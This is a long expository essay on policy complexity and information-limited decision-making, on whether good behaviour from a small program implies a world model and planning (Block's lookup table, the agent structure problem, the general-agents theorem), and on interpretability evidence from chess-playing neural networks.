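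Suppose two situations are equally likely, each has its own right action, and choosing the right action earns one point. By symmetry, the agent takes each action half the time overall, so the formula implies that it chooses the right action with probability e^β/(1 + e^β).

| Accuracy | Policy complexity | β |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 2.20 |
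| 99% | 0.92 bits | 4.60 |
| 100% | 1 bit | unlimited |

An agent that ignores the situation earns half a point on average. Always choosing correctly takes 1 bit of information about the situation. The first 0.53 bits raise accuracy by 40 percentage points, and the remaining 0.47 bits add only 10. In general, the best achievable reward rises with information at a rate of 1/β, which falls as the agent uses more information.

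If the first situation occurs 80 per cent of the time, the agent can earn an average of 0.8 points without using any information, by always taking the action that suits that situation. Reaching 90 per cent accuracy then requires only 0.25 bits, but the agent chooses wrongly 1.6 per cent of the time in the common situation and 44 per cent of the time in the rare one.

### What the formula predicts

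The most distinctive prediction is that an agent short of information will repeat its common actions even where they are wrong. Softmax, a widely used formula for noisy choice, leaves out the factor P(a). With the same β as in the last example, a softmax agent would choose wrongly 10 per cent of the time in both situations. As β approaches zero, the softmax agent's choices become completely random, whereas the agent with limited information settles on the action that is best overall. Its repetition of that action looks like a habit, but it results from a shortage of information rather than a stored response to a particular situation.

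Both formulas predict graded randomness. The agent makes small mistakes more often than costly ones, and it makes fewer of both as β rises.

Response times should also increase with policy complexity. In *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) assume that the brain stores situations in an efficient code and reads it at a constant number of bits per second. A choice then takes a fixed time for the movement plus a time proportional to the policy complexity.

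Using more information can make a choice take longer, which gives an agent a reason to use less than it could. Suppose a quick choice takes 0.5 seconds and earns 0.6 points on average, while a careful one takes 0.8 seconds and earns 0.75. If the next choice comes immediately, quick choices earn 1.2 points a second and careful ones earn 0.94. If the agent has to wait two seconds after each choice, careful choices earn more, at 0.27 points a second compared with 0.24 for quick ones.

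### Experiments with people

Lai and Gershman tested these predictions on 200 people online. Participants saw one of three images at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys was most likely to earn a reward. They usually had two seconds to respond. Each of the three tasks had two versions, and the table shows the effect of the change in the second version. The numbers are effect sizes, meaning the average difference divided by its standard deviation across participants.

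| Change in the second version | Policy complexity | Reward | Preference for the common key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image appears three times as often as each of the others | No significant change | Higher (0.34) | 0.25 and 0.15 for the two rarer images |
| One key is right for all three images, and two of the images also have a second right key | Lower (0.20) | Higher (0.89) | 0.31 and 0.34 for the two images with a choice |
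| The time limit falls from two seconds to one | Lower (0.50) | Lower (0.49) | 0.32 for the image where this key is not the best |

In the first task, when participants pressed a wrong key for a rarer image, it tended to be the key that was correct for the common image, although the other wrong key was equally likely to earn a reward. In the second task, participants preferred the key that worked for every image, although the alternative always earned a reward too. Softmax doesn't predict either preference, nor does a rival model that combines reward learning with working memory.

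In the third task, two of the three images had the same correct key. Under time pressure, participants mistakenly pressed this shared key more often for the third image, but they didn't press the third image's key significantly more often for the other two. If the time limit had only made them clumsier, both kinds of mistake should have increased.

People with more complex policies also took longer to respond, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67 in all three tasks. On their own, these correlations could simply reflect some participants not trying and pressing keys quickly and at random.

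Experiments that change the conditions for the same person are therefore better evidence. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 198 people chose among four keys, with a wait of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds between trials. With longer waits, they responded more slowly, used more complex policies and were less likely to press a common key when it was wrong. In a second experiment, 99 people used more complex policies and took longer to respond when there were more images to tell apart. A standard model, in which evidence for each option builds up until the evidence for one reaches a threshold, reproduced the increase in complexity but not the change in response times.

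The preference for common actions may also grow with the number of images. Lai and Gershman reanalysed an earlier experiment with 40 people and found a slight increase, though not a steady one.

### Reaction times in longer tasks

The choices in these experiments are separate, but most agents make a series of choices that affect one another. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) extends the theory to such tasks with an algorithm related to Q-learning. The learner keeps a running average of how often it takes each action. After each step, it subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to ln[π(a | s)/P(a)] for the action it took. An action that is unusual for the agent therefore needs a higher reward to be worth taking.

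Wu and Sims trained this learner in two small grid worlds, a frozen lake with holes and a grid with a cliff along the direct route to the goal. Heavier penalties led to simpler policies and lower rewards. They assumed that reaction time in each square is a baseline plus an amount proportional to the information the policy uses there. With a heavy penalty, predicted reaction times fell close to the baseline in much of the grid, but stayed higher near the holes and the goal and on the narrow path above the cliff, where a wrong step loses a lot of reward.

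This is only a prediction about where people should slow down. Wu and Sims set the baseline and scale arbitrarily and did not fit the model to human data.

Wu and Sims also moved the learner through 20 versions of each world, with 100 attempts in each. With a light penalty, the learner's reward dropped more sharply after each switch but ended up higher than with a heavy penalty. The smaller drop under a heavy penalty is weak evidence of better generalisation, because a learner that gets less reward has less to lose. With very heavy penalties, reward sometimes rose across a switch, but Wu and Sims point out that the learner may not have finished learning in the previous version.

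### Information limits in trained controllers

Experiments with simulated robots give stronger evidence about generalisation. *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies* (Malloy, Sims and colleagues, 2020) replaces the bonus for acting randomly in Soft Actor-Critic, a popular training method, with a penalty on policy complexity. The bonus discourages an agent from doing the same thing in every situation, but the penalty doesn't, because such an agent uses no information about its situation.

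They trained controllers to balance a double pendulum and to make a four-legged "ant" walk. Then they changed physical properties such as friction, mass and gravity, first by up to 5 per cent and then by 5 to 10 per cent. The controllers trained with the complexity penalty kept their performance, while those trained with the random-action bonus got considerably worse. Controllers whose complexity penalty faded during training also got considerably worse, which suggests that the policy must still be simple at the end of training. The advantage was clearer for the ant, but that comparison used only eight agents.

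A controller can further reduce the information it takes in by predicting what it will observe. If a car is travelling steadily along an empty road, its next camera image contains little that the driver couldn't have predicted. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) trained agents with three parts: an encoder that summarises each observation, a model that predicts the next summary, and a policy that chooses an action from the summary. Training penalises the agent only for information that the model didn't predict, so the agent can use fewer bits by predicting better or by staying in situations that are easy to predict.

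On a simulated walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, this method scored 3,562. A method with memory but without the explicit prediction model scored 1,978, and two methods that compressed each observation separately scored around 530. In a driving simulation that rewarded speed and penalised collisions, agents with tight information limits overtook fewer cars and stayed farther behind the car in front. Overtaking requires precise information about where the other cars are.

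The compressed policies also performed better with missing observations, deliberately misleading ones, heavier bodies and slippery ground. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an agent limited to C units of information per run loses at most a fraction √(C/2) of the maximum reward if it acts without any further observations. Once C reaches 2, which takes only about ten observations at 0.3 bits each, this limit on the loss equals the entire maximum reward, so the evidence for robustness comes mainly from the experiments. The main drawback was that agents with tight limits often earned less on the task they had trained for, which Eysenbach and colleagues consider probably unavoidable.

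### A real limit or a description of noise?

Every policy has some amount of mutual information, so a low value doesn't show that anything limits the agent, which may be careless or still learning. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, point out that when the best policy uses all actions equally often, the formula reduces to softmax. In such tasks, limited information and noisy choice predict the same behaviour.

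The theory does more than redescribe behavior when it predicts which mistakes people will make, as in Lai and Gershman's first two tasks. But participants only slightly favored the predicted mistakes, and a tendency to repeat recent key presses could contribute to that preference. Most participants also earned less than the maximum reward possible for the amount of information they used, so they must have had other sources of error.

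Even if information use is constrained, the limit may not be a fixed capacity. Lai and Gershman found that average policy complexity was about the same in the standard versions of their three tasks, and that people who used more information in one task tended to use more in the others (correlations of 0.43 to 0.57). This consistency could reflect how much information each person was able to use or how hard they chose to try, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

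*Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) provides evidence against a fixed capacity. In four experiments, people used more information when waits were longer, when there were more images and when correct answers paid more. They still used less information than would have earned them the most, even after allowing for the time it takes to use it. The best explanation was that each extra bit of policy complexity takes more mental effort than the last.

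If so, people stop when another bit isn't worth the effort, which could look like a capacity limit. Their policies became more complex even between six and seven images, so they had not reached a ceiling. But Liu, Gershman and Bari fitted the cost curves after seeing the data. In one condition, a correct answer paid at most 0.025 cents, compared with 0.024 for a wrong one, so people motivated only by money should have ignored the images. They didn't, so the researchers had to add an assumption for that condition that people cared about being right.

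Economists have tested the same quantity under the name rational inattention, usually assuming that each bit takes the same effort. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, found that people's mistakes respond less to incentives than this model implies. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found that people adjust their attention to incentives, but not in the way constant effort per bit predicts. A model in which some situations are harder to tell apart than others fitted better. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard situations are to tell apart. If both options are equally likely, telling 50 dots from 51 counts as 1 bit, just as telling 10 dots from 90 does.

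An agent may also use little information because it overlooks some of its options. Liu and Gershman consider a task with six equally likely situations, each with a different right action. Someone who thinks of only three of the six actions can use at most 1.58 bits of information about the situation and be right at most half the time, even with unlimited capacity for connecting situations to actions. Policy complexity measures how much information the agent uses, but we can't tell from a low value alone why it didn't use more.

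## What good behaviour from a small program shows about its inner structure

A lookup table and a program with the same policy also have the same policy complexity, because the measure depends only on which actions the agent takes in which situations. Other tests of behaviour can't distinguish them either, because a table that lists the program's responses can pass any test the program can. Size provides further evidence, since an observer who knows that a well-behaved agent runs on a small program can rule out a complete table. It is much less clear whether the observer can also conclude that the program has a world model, or that it chooses actions by searching through their consequences.

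### A machine that converses from stored answers

The best-known example of good behaviour without such structure is a lookup table for holding conversations. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) traces the idea to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy argued that a definition of thinking must involve how a machine arrives at its responses. The philosopher Ned Block worked out the example in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

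In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, only finitely many conversations are possible, because people type at a limited speed. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed all the conversations in which one party's remarks are always sensible.

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
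3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is over.

In a second version, the programmers choose one reply to each remark the judge could type at each point. This is a history table, with the judge's remarks as observations. McDermott points out that the table must also store the timing of the replies. Block had suggested that the programmers could imitate his Aunt Bertha, and the judge would become suspicious if the imitation divided 40,803 by 203 as quickly as it added 347 and 702.

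Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliant moves are no evidence that the person copying them is brilliant. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agreed that the machine isn't intelligent but argued that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this.

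### Could such a table exist?

The table could not exist in the known universe. McDermott limits the judge to 500 characters at a time, mostly made up of the 10,000 most common words, and estimates that this leaves 3.3 × 10^367 possible remarks. The volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any atom. With 50 exchanges in an hour, the tree of conversations has more than 10^18,000 nodes. (McDermott gives 10^17,500, but multiplying 3.3 × 10^367 by itself 50 times gives about 10^18,376.)

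Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold in every conceivable case. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot answered that Turing never proposed a definition. If the test only has to work in the actual world, a machine that can't exist in the actual world doesn't count against it. Dowe and Hajek responded by adding a requirement that the program be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress information about the world.

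Programming tricks can shrink the table, but they also change what kind of program it is. A complete table needs a separate branch for every name the judge could give in a sentence like "My name is Pradeep", but a program that stores the name and inserts it later needs only one. McDermott argues that such tricks barely reduce the table's total size, and that nobody has a realistic proposal for reducing it much further without solving the hard problems of language and knowledge representation, which would mean the program was no longer trivial.

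Another reply is that something intelligent had to fill in the table. Block says so himself, but he doesn't think this makes the machine intelligent. McDermott agrees that if actors imagined all the conversations, the table would be a recording of their thoughts. But he says that if a program can model a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert that program into a table. He regards this table as an optimised version of the program, so anyone who considers the program intelligent can't simply dismiss the table.

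On either account, a good conversation is evidence of a great deal of computation, some or all of which may have happened before the conversation began.

### The agent structure problem

In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Roughly, a program has agent-like architecture if it has a goal and a world model, and searches for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* collects later work on this question.

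It may take an agent-like process to find a giant table that behaves like an agent, so such a table isn't necessarily a counterexample to the conjecture. The longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever brought the program to the observer's attention. The last possibility covers a short program that prints every possible table, since someone still has to pick out the one that behaves like an excellent agent.

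This version is easier to defend, but we learn less from it about the program itself. Digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* respond to a given stimulus with a fixed routine. There may be no search inside the wasp, but evolution selected among many variants of its ancestors. If evolution counts as the search and the ancestral environment as the world model, the wasp fits the conjecture without doing any planning.

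johnswentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, considers a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states, and asks whether it must contain a world model and a search process. In the comments, Alex Flint offered the example of a virus that steers a whole population into coughing. Others replied that the virus doesn't do this robustly, since people develop immunity and invent vaccines. johnswentworth said that he had meant to include robustness in the problem.

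Flint also described a planner whose world model would be hard to find. It starts with some plan and repeats three steps.

1. Draw several candidate world models.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the evidence.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to suit each model, with larger adjustments for models with higher scores.

According to Flint, this program should reach the same plan as an agent that first works out what to believe and then plans, though it will generally take more computation. But it never stores an overall view of the world. So even if good behaviour did imply modelling and planning, an observer might not find a separate part of the program for each.

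Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, turns the question into something closer to mathematics.

1. Choose a varied class of environments and a class of programs.
2. Run every program in every environment for T steps and measure its overall performance.
3. Discard every program whose performance falls more than ε short of the ideal.
4. Discard every program whose description is longer than ℓ bits.
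5. Find the minimum amount of agent structure that the remaining programs must have, as a function of T, ε and ℓ.

The fourth step removes tables, because their number of rows grows exponentially with T. Too strict a limit would leave no program that performs well, so Altair sets it no lower than the length of a program that really is an agent. The hope is that the minimum rises as T increases and as ε and ℓ fall.

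Altair says this isn't yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined "amount of agent structure". The minimum could also be zero, if some short programs perform perfectly without any agent structure. Instead of limiting program length, one can keep adding environments until any given finite table lacks a row for some situation.

### How small can a table be?

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, by Alfred Harwood, calculates how long a lookup-table program must be. Suppose a program answers correctly on all D different inputs that an observer tests. Harwood counts it as a lookup table if it stores a code for every input and every output and searches through them. The codes may be as short as possible, and the program may include a procedure for encoding and decoding.

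1. The table has 2D cells, one for each input and one for each output. If entry i appears n_i times and its code is l_i bits long, the table takes up Σ n_i × l_i bits, summed over the different entries.
2. The program must be able to tell where one code ends and the next begins. By a theorem called the Kraft–McMillan inequality, this requires Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1, so only a few codes can be very short.
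3. The total is smallest when 2^(−l_i) is proportional to n_i, which means that common entries get short codes. Since the n_i add up to 2D, the best length is l_i = log₂(2D/n_i).
4. The table therefore takes up at least

Σ n_i × log₂(2D/n_i) bits.

If all the entries are different, every n_i is 1 and the bound becomes 2D × log₂(2D). For 1,000 tested pairs, this is 2,000 × log₂ 2,000, or about 21,932 bits. A shorter program that gives all 1,000 answers correctly can't be a table of this kind. For a program of 10,000 bits, 502 correct answers are enough to rule out such a table. Repeated outputs lower the bound. It falls to about 12,966 bits if the 1,000 answers are split equally between "yes" and "no".

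The bound applies only to tables that store their inputs, and many tables don't need to. If the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000, each row's position identifies its input. The table can then store only the yes-or-no answers, which take 1,000 bits. This is still an ordinary lookup table, but it is less than a tenth as long as the bound requires.

A program can also use a hash function, a formula that turns an input into a row number. For example, the function f(x) = (x mod 10)² squares the last digit of x. A program can compute the last digit and look up its square in a table with ten rows, and it will be right for every whole number an observer tests. When commenters raised cases like this, Harwood replied that such a program is more than a table, because the step that finds the last digit captures something important about the function. He agreed that ruling out a table anywhere inside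 the program depends on the number of different outputs, which here is only ten.

A weaker conclusion holds for any kind of program, because there are far fewer short programs than long tables. If a program shorter than 990 bits answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, the answers have a regularity found in fewer than one in 1,000 possible sets of answers. The program uses that regularity, but it may do so by planning, hashing or some other shortcut.

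One commenter on Harwood's post saw little difference between computing a function and compressing its table very well. Harwood replied that the two differ on new inputs. A finite table that doesn't cover every possible input must eventually fail, while a program that computes the function keeps giving the right answer.

### Does compactness favour search?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that selecting for compact policies can favour programs that search. Some tasks require complicated behaviour, while training methods tend to produce simple programs. A program that searches is a compressed version of its own policy, because it only has to store a way of finding good actions, not every action. It can also work out the important features of its environment as it runs, so they don't have to be built in.

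The argument depends on how varied the task is. The 200-bit table for a single 10 × 10 maze leaves little room for a search procedure. But an agent that receives a map and has to take the shortest route through any maze of this size would need a separate table for each of up to 2^180, or about 10^54, maps. One search procedure of perhaps a few thousand bits can handle them all.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that a stored list of best actions is infeasible in any complex setting. They conclude that a system that reliably picks the best action must represent how good each action would be, and so must have, in effect, a world model. In their example, someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus has to know that rain makes walking worse and delays make the bus worse.

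A program too small to contain a complete table can still behave well without a world model. It can use heuristics, which are short rules that lead to good actions without predicting their results. One example is the rule "always pull left" for the 1,000 slot machines. Chapman's block-copying program also works without predicting the outcome of any move.

Altair gives the example of wall-following, which is enough if none of the mazes has loops and the agent only has to reach the end. Wall-following takes a shorter program than planning, so a size limit that excludes the lookup table may also exclude a planner and leave only wall-following.

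A more demanding task can rule out one heuristic, but another may work instead. A wall-follower can circle forever in a maze with loops, but an agent that marks the passages it has used can get out of any finite maze without predicting where they lead. Showing that compactness leads to search therefore requires showing that a searching program is shorter than every heuristic that performs equally well. Comparing the searching program with a lookup table can't establish this.

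Time limits also matter, since description length doesn't measure running time. If the agent has to act quickly, a longer program with more stored rules may perform better than a short program that runs a slow search.

Pressure to learn faster can favour an explicit model. In the discussion of johnswentworth's post, Flint imagines a computer that builds robots and each day makes more of the kind that did best the day before. The world model in this process is hard to locate. The engineers then speed the process up by training a program to predict how well a new design will do and searching for designs that it predicts will do well. The system now clearly has a model and a search process, but the engineers added them to save time, not to make the program shorter.

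### The good regulator theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the good regulator theorem proves much less than its apparent conclusion, that successful control always requires a model. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the theorem in 1970 under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model in which each state's action represents that state. But the policy can assign the same action to every state.

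Suppose a device observes the state of a system, a number from 1 to 6, and responds with a number of its own. If the outcome is the difference between the two numbers, the device can keep the outcome at zero only by copying what it observes. Its responses then carry full information about the system's state. If the outcome is just the device's own number, it can keep the outcome constant by always responding with 3. Both policies are deterministic, but the second gives the same response whatever the system does, so calling it a model of the system is misleading.

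### What competence at many goals reveals

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result by assuming that the agent succeeds at many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The observer gives the agent a goal, and the agent chooses its actions without randomness.

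A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any agent could achieve.

The theorem is that an observer can then work out the probability p of any transition from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

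√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

To see how this works, suppose pressing a button in a certain room opens a door with probability 0.3. The observer wants to find this number without watching the door. The observer offers the agent a choice between two tasks, each of which requires it to return to the room and press the button 50 times:

- Start by pressing the button, and have the door open at most k times out of 50.
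- Start with some other action, and have the door open more than k times out of 50.

The agent's first action shows which task it has chosen. The observer asks what the agent would do for each k from 0 to 50. The probability that the door opens at most 14 times is 0.447, so at k = 14 the best agent chooses "more than 14". At k = 15 the probability is 0.569, so the agent switches to "at most 15". The observer divides 15 by 50 and gets 0.3, using only the agent's first choices and without running any trials.

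A less capable agent might switch at a slightly different point. If δ is 0.2, the agent may choose the worse task as long as that task's probability of success is at least 80 per cent of the better one's. In this example, it could switch at 14 instead of 15, giving an estimate of 0.28. The theorem's general limit on the error is wider. Fifty trials correspond to a goal of depth 101, so the error is at most √[2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / (100 × 0.8)], or about 0.072.

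| Depth of goals | Agent's success, as a share of the best possible | Largest error when p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100% | 0.065 |
| 101 | 80% | 0.072 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.205 |
| 10,001 | 80% | 0.007 |
| 10,001 | 10% | 0.020 |

If an agent meets the standard for very long goals, its behaviour thus reveals the probability quite precisely, even if its success rate is low. Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.001, the estimate from an agent of depth 101 with δ = 0.2 can be off by up to 0.005, five times the probability. The agent can treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

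Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result doesn't extend to myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve in the next step. Such an agent only has to identify the action most likely to work. If it prefers one button to another, the two might work 90 and 10 per cent of the time, or 2 and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that a perfect myopic agent's choices don't guarantee any useful bounds on the transition probabilities. With longer goals, the observer can compare repeated outcomes of the same action, so the agent's choices depend on how likely the outcome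 is.

The theorem avoids the main weakness of Dewey's construction, which gives a utility function for any table, however badly the agent behaves. Here the observer supplies the goals and measures success in the real environment, so most tables don't meet the condition. The observer also recovers the environment's actual probabilities, whereas Savage's theorem derives probabilities from an agent's preferences, and those probabilities may have nothing to do with how the world works.

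### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the original assumptions.

An agent that randomises reveals less, because it can divide its choices between the two tasks. The observer must then estimate the probability of each first action and find where the agent's preference changes. For 50 trials, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the limit on the error rises from 0.072 to about 0.124. The proof also requires δ to be less than 0.5, because an agent that flips a fair coin between the two tasks always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about p.

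Cifuentes proves that the same limit holds when the agent can't fully observe the state of the environment, even when all the states look identical. The goals still refer to the true states, so after its first action, the agent can move at random and will eventually return to the right room and press the button often enough, without ever knowing where it is. It needs to know p only to choose between the tasks at the start.

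Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know any transition probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, because moving at random would no longer be good enough.

The extension also simplifies the goals. "At most 15 openings out of 50" covers an enormous number of sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes instead offers a choice between just two sequences, such as one opening or s failures in a row. With p = 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.343, so a perfect agent prefers three failures to one opening. The chance of four failures in a row is 0.240, so it prefers one opening to four failures. The observer can conclude that p lies between about 0.276 and 0.318. This takes goals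 of depth 9, compared with 101 in the earlier example.

### What it means to contain a world model

All these methods use only the agent's inputs and outputs, so they work just as well on a lookup table. The theorem defines an agent as a mapping from goals and histories to actions, which is what a table lists.

In the button example, the relevant part of the table has 51 rows, one for each k from 0 to 50. The first 15 rows contain the other action, and the remaining 36 contain "press the button". The observer gets the estimate of 0.3 by counting the first group and dividing by 50. The table contains the probability in the sense that someone can calculate it from the entries, just as a table of moves for a maze without loops contains a map of the maze.

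The theorem doesn't show that the agent "contains" the probability in the sense of also having a component that stores it and uses it to predict what will happen. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their title, and their conclusion that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, are easy to read as claims about how the agent works, but the proof supports a claim about information. Barring extraordinary luck, whatever produced the policy, whether a designer, evolution or training, must have got the information from somewhere. The result is still important because it means that an agent can't become competent at long and varied goals while avoiding the difficulty of learning how its environment works.

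The two meanings have different consequences when something changes. Suppose the door now opens with probability 0.4. An agent that stores this number changes it once, and all its choices adjust. In the table, the switch moves from k = 15 to k = 20, so five of the 51 rows need new entries, as do other rows for goals that involve the door. The table also has no row for a new type of goal, even though an observer could work out what to do from the existing rows.

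Size can help rule out the table here too, but only if the agent is competent at far more goals than the proof uses. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. Asking about each with 51 values of k takes 102,000 rows for the first action, which easily fit on a computer. But if every combination of alternatives counts as a separate goal, there are more than 2^(2^200) goals of depth 2 alone. No table could list a response to each, so a physical agent that handles them all has to compute its responses.

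An obvious way for a small program to behave well is to store a world model and use a planner with it. But the program could also mix modelling and planning together, as Flint's program does, or use some shorter method that nobody has thought of. To find out which method it uses, an observer has to examine the program itself, for example by changing part of its internal state and checking whether its choices change as they would if the world had changed.

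## Whether trained neural networks store answers or compute them

Researchers can examine how a trained neural network produces its answers because they can read and change every number inside it. They have found both stored patterns and multi-step computation, sometimes in the same network. These findings bear on two recent theories that describe language models as something like lookup tables.

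### Two versions of the table view

In *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), an unfinished draft, Cunningham proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Models have seen far more data than any person but are worse at generalising from it, so a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than a person's. For example, a person who plays chess well should be only a little worse at "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules, but a language model should be much worse.

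Cunningham makes an exception for rare tasks that split easily into common ones. For example, hardly anyone has ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but both parts of the question are common. The same idea would explain why models tend to fail at tasks that take people a long time. Long tasks have more parts, so one of them is more likely to be rare.

The other theory, which appeared on an AI-safety forum in March 2026, describes the inside of a language model as a huge collection of circuits, each a small computation with a limited number of steps. The circuits are stored in superposition, meaning that many of them overlap in the same neurons. A quick, shallow process selects the circuits that suit the input, and this selection is the part that resembles a lookup table. The forum author guessed that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer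 than a quadrillion circuits.

On this view, a model can be very capable without the agent structure discussed in the previous section. The author had noticed that models often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to build a better strategy.

### Answers, narrow rules and general procedures

A network could learn to multiply in several ways. It could store products, like a times table. It could store many narrow rules, such as "to multiply by 10, add a zero". Or it could run a general procedure, such as long multiplication. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

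| What the network has learned | Rare tasks | Altered versions of familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Fails unless a stored case is close enough to copy | Gives the answer to the original |
| Narrow rules | Succeeds where its rules apply or combine | Partly right, because some of the rules still hold |
| A general procedure | Succeeds apart from slips, which add up in long tasks | Succeeds if the procedure can take the change into account |

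The condition in the last row matters because a system can fail at an altered task even if it hasn't merely stored its answers. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches through possible continuations. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) point out in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* that it can't play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Stockfish is designed to seek checkmate, and when it plays Black in Horde, there is no king to attack.

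### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without searching. They used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. The evaluation produced 15.3 billion action values and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these values. To play, the network predicts the value of each legal move and picks the highest.

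The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data. It is also too small to store that data directly. At 32 bits per parameter, it has about 0.56 bits for each training value, but storing a value at the precision used in training takes 7 bits.

These results rule out a table of stored answers but not a large collection of narrow rules. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network learned an approximate version of Stockfish's algorithm. But they tested whether the network's values were similar to Stockfish's, and a different method could have produced similar values.

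The network's playing strength depends on its opponents. It reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. A 200-point Elo advantage corresponds to scoring about 76 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues described the 2895 rating as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid that label because they think justifying it would require tests in slow games, which nobody has done with such networks.

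Search still adds a great deal. Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, which combines a neural network with a tree search. It was rated 2418 when it used only the network's estimates of who will win, and 2858 when it ran 400 simulations per move. That difference is enough to score about 93 per cent against the version without search. Better networks also help engines that search. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new network of about the same size as Leela's previous one made the engine more than 100 points stronger.

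Later work suggests that some skills are fairly separate in networks that play without search. Miłosz and colleagues trained a recent Leela network further through self-play without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved more at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points. If the network used a single general procedure for choosing good moves, the puzzle training would probably have improved both its tactics and its playing strength.

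The extra training also seems to have reordered moves that the network already ranked highly. In 71 per cent of the puzzles that the original network got wrong, it had ranked the solution second. The extra training didn't recover any solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5 per cent.

### Unfamiliar boards

Mészáros and colleagues tested a chess network on positions unlike any in its training data. They trained it on the same collection of games, but to predict Stockfish's best move directly. They first removed about 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

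| Positions | Legal moves | Same choice as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the types removed from training | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Agreement is low for Chess960 partly because several opening moves are about equally good. On the boards crowded with knights, however, the network could still move the pieces correctly but had almost no ability to pick the best move. One would expect this from a collection of rules, some of which apply much more widely than others.

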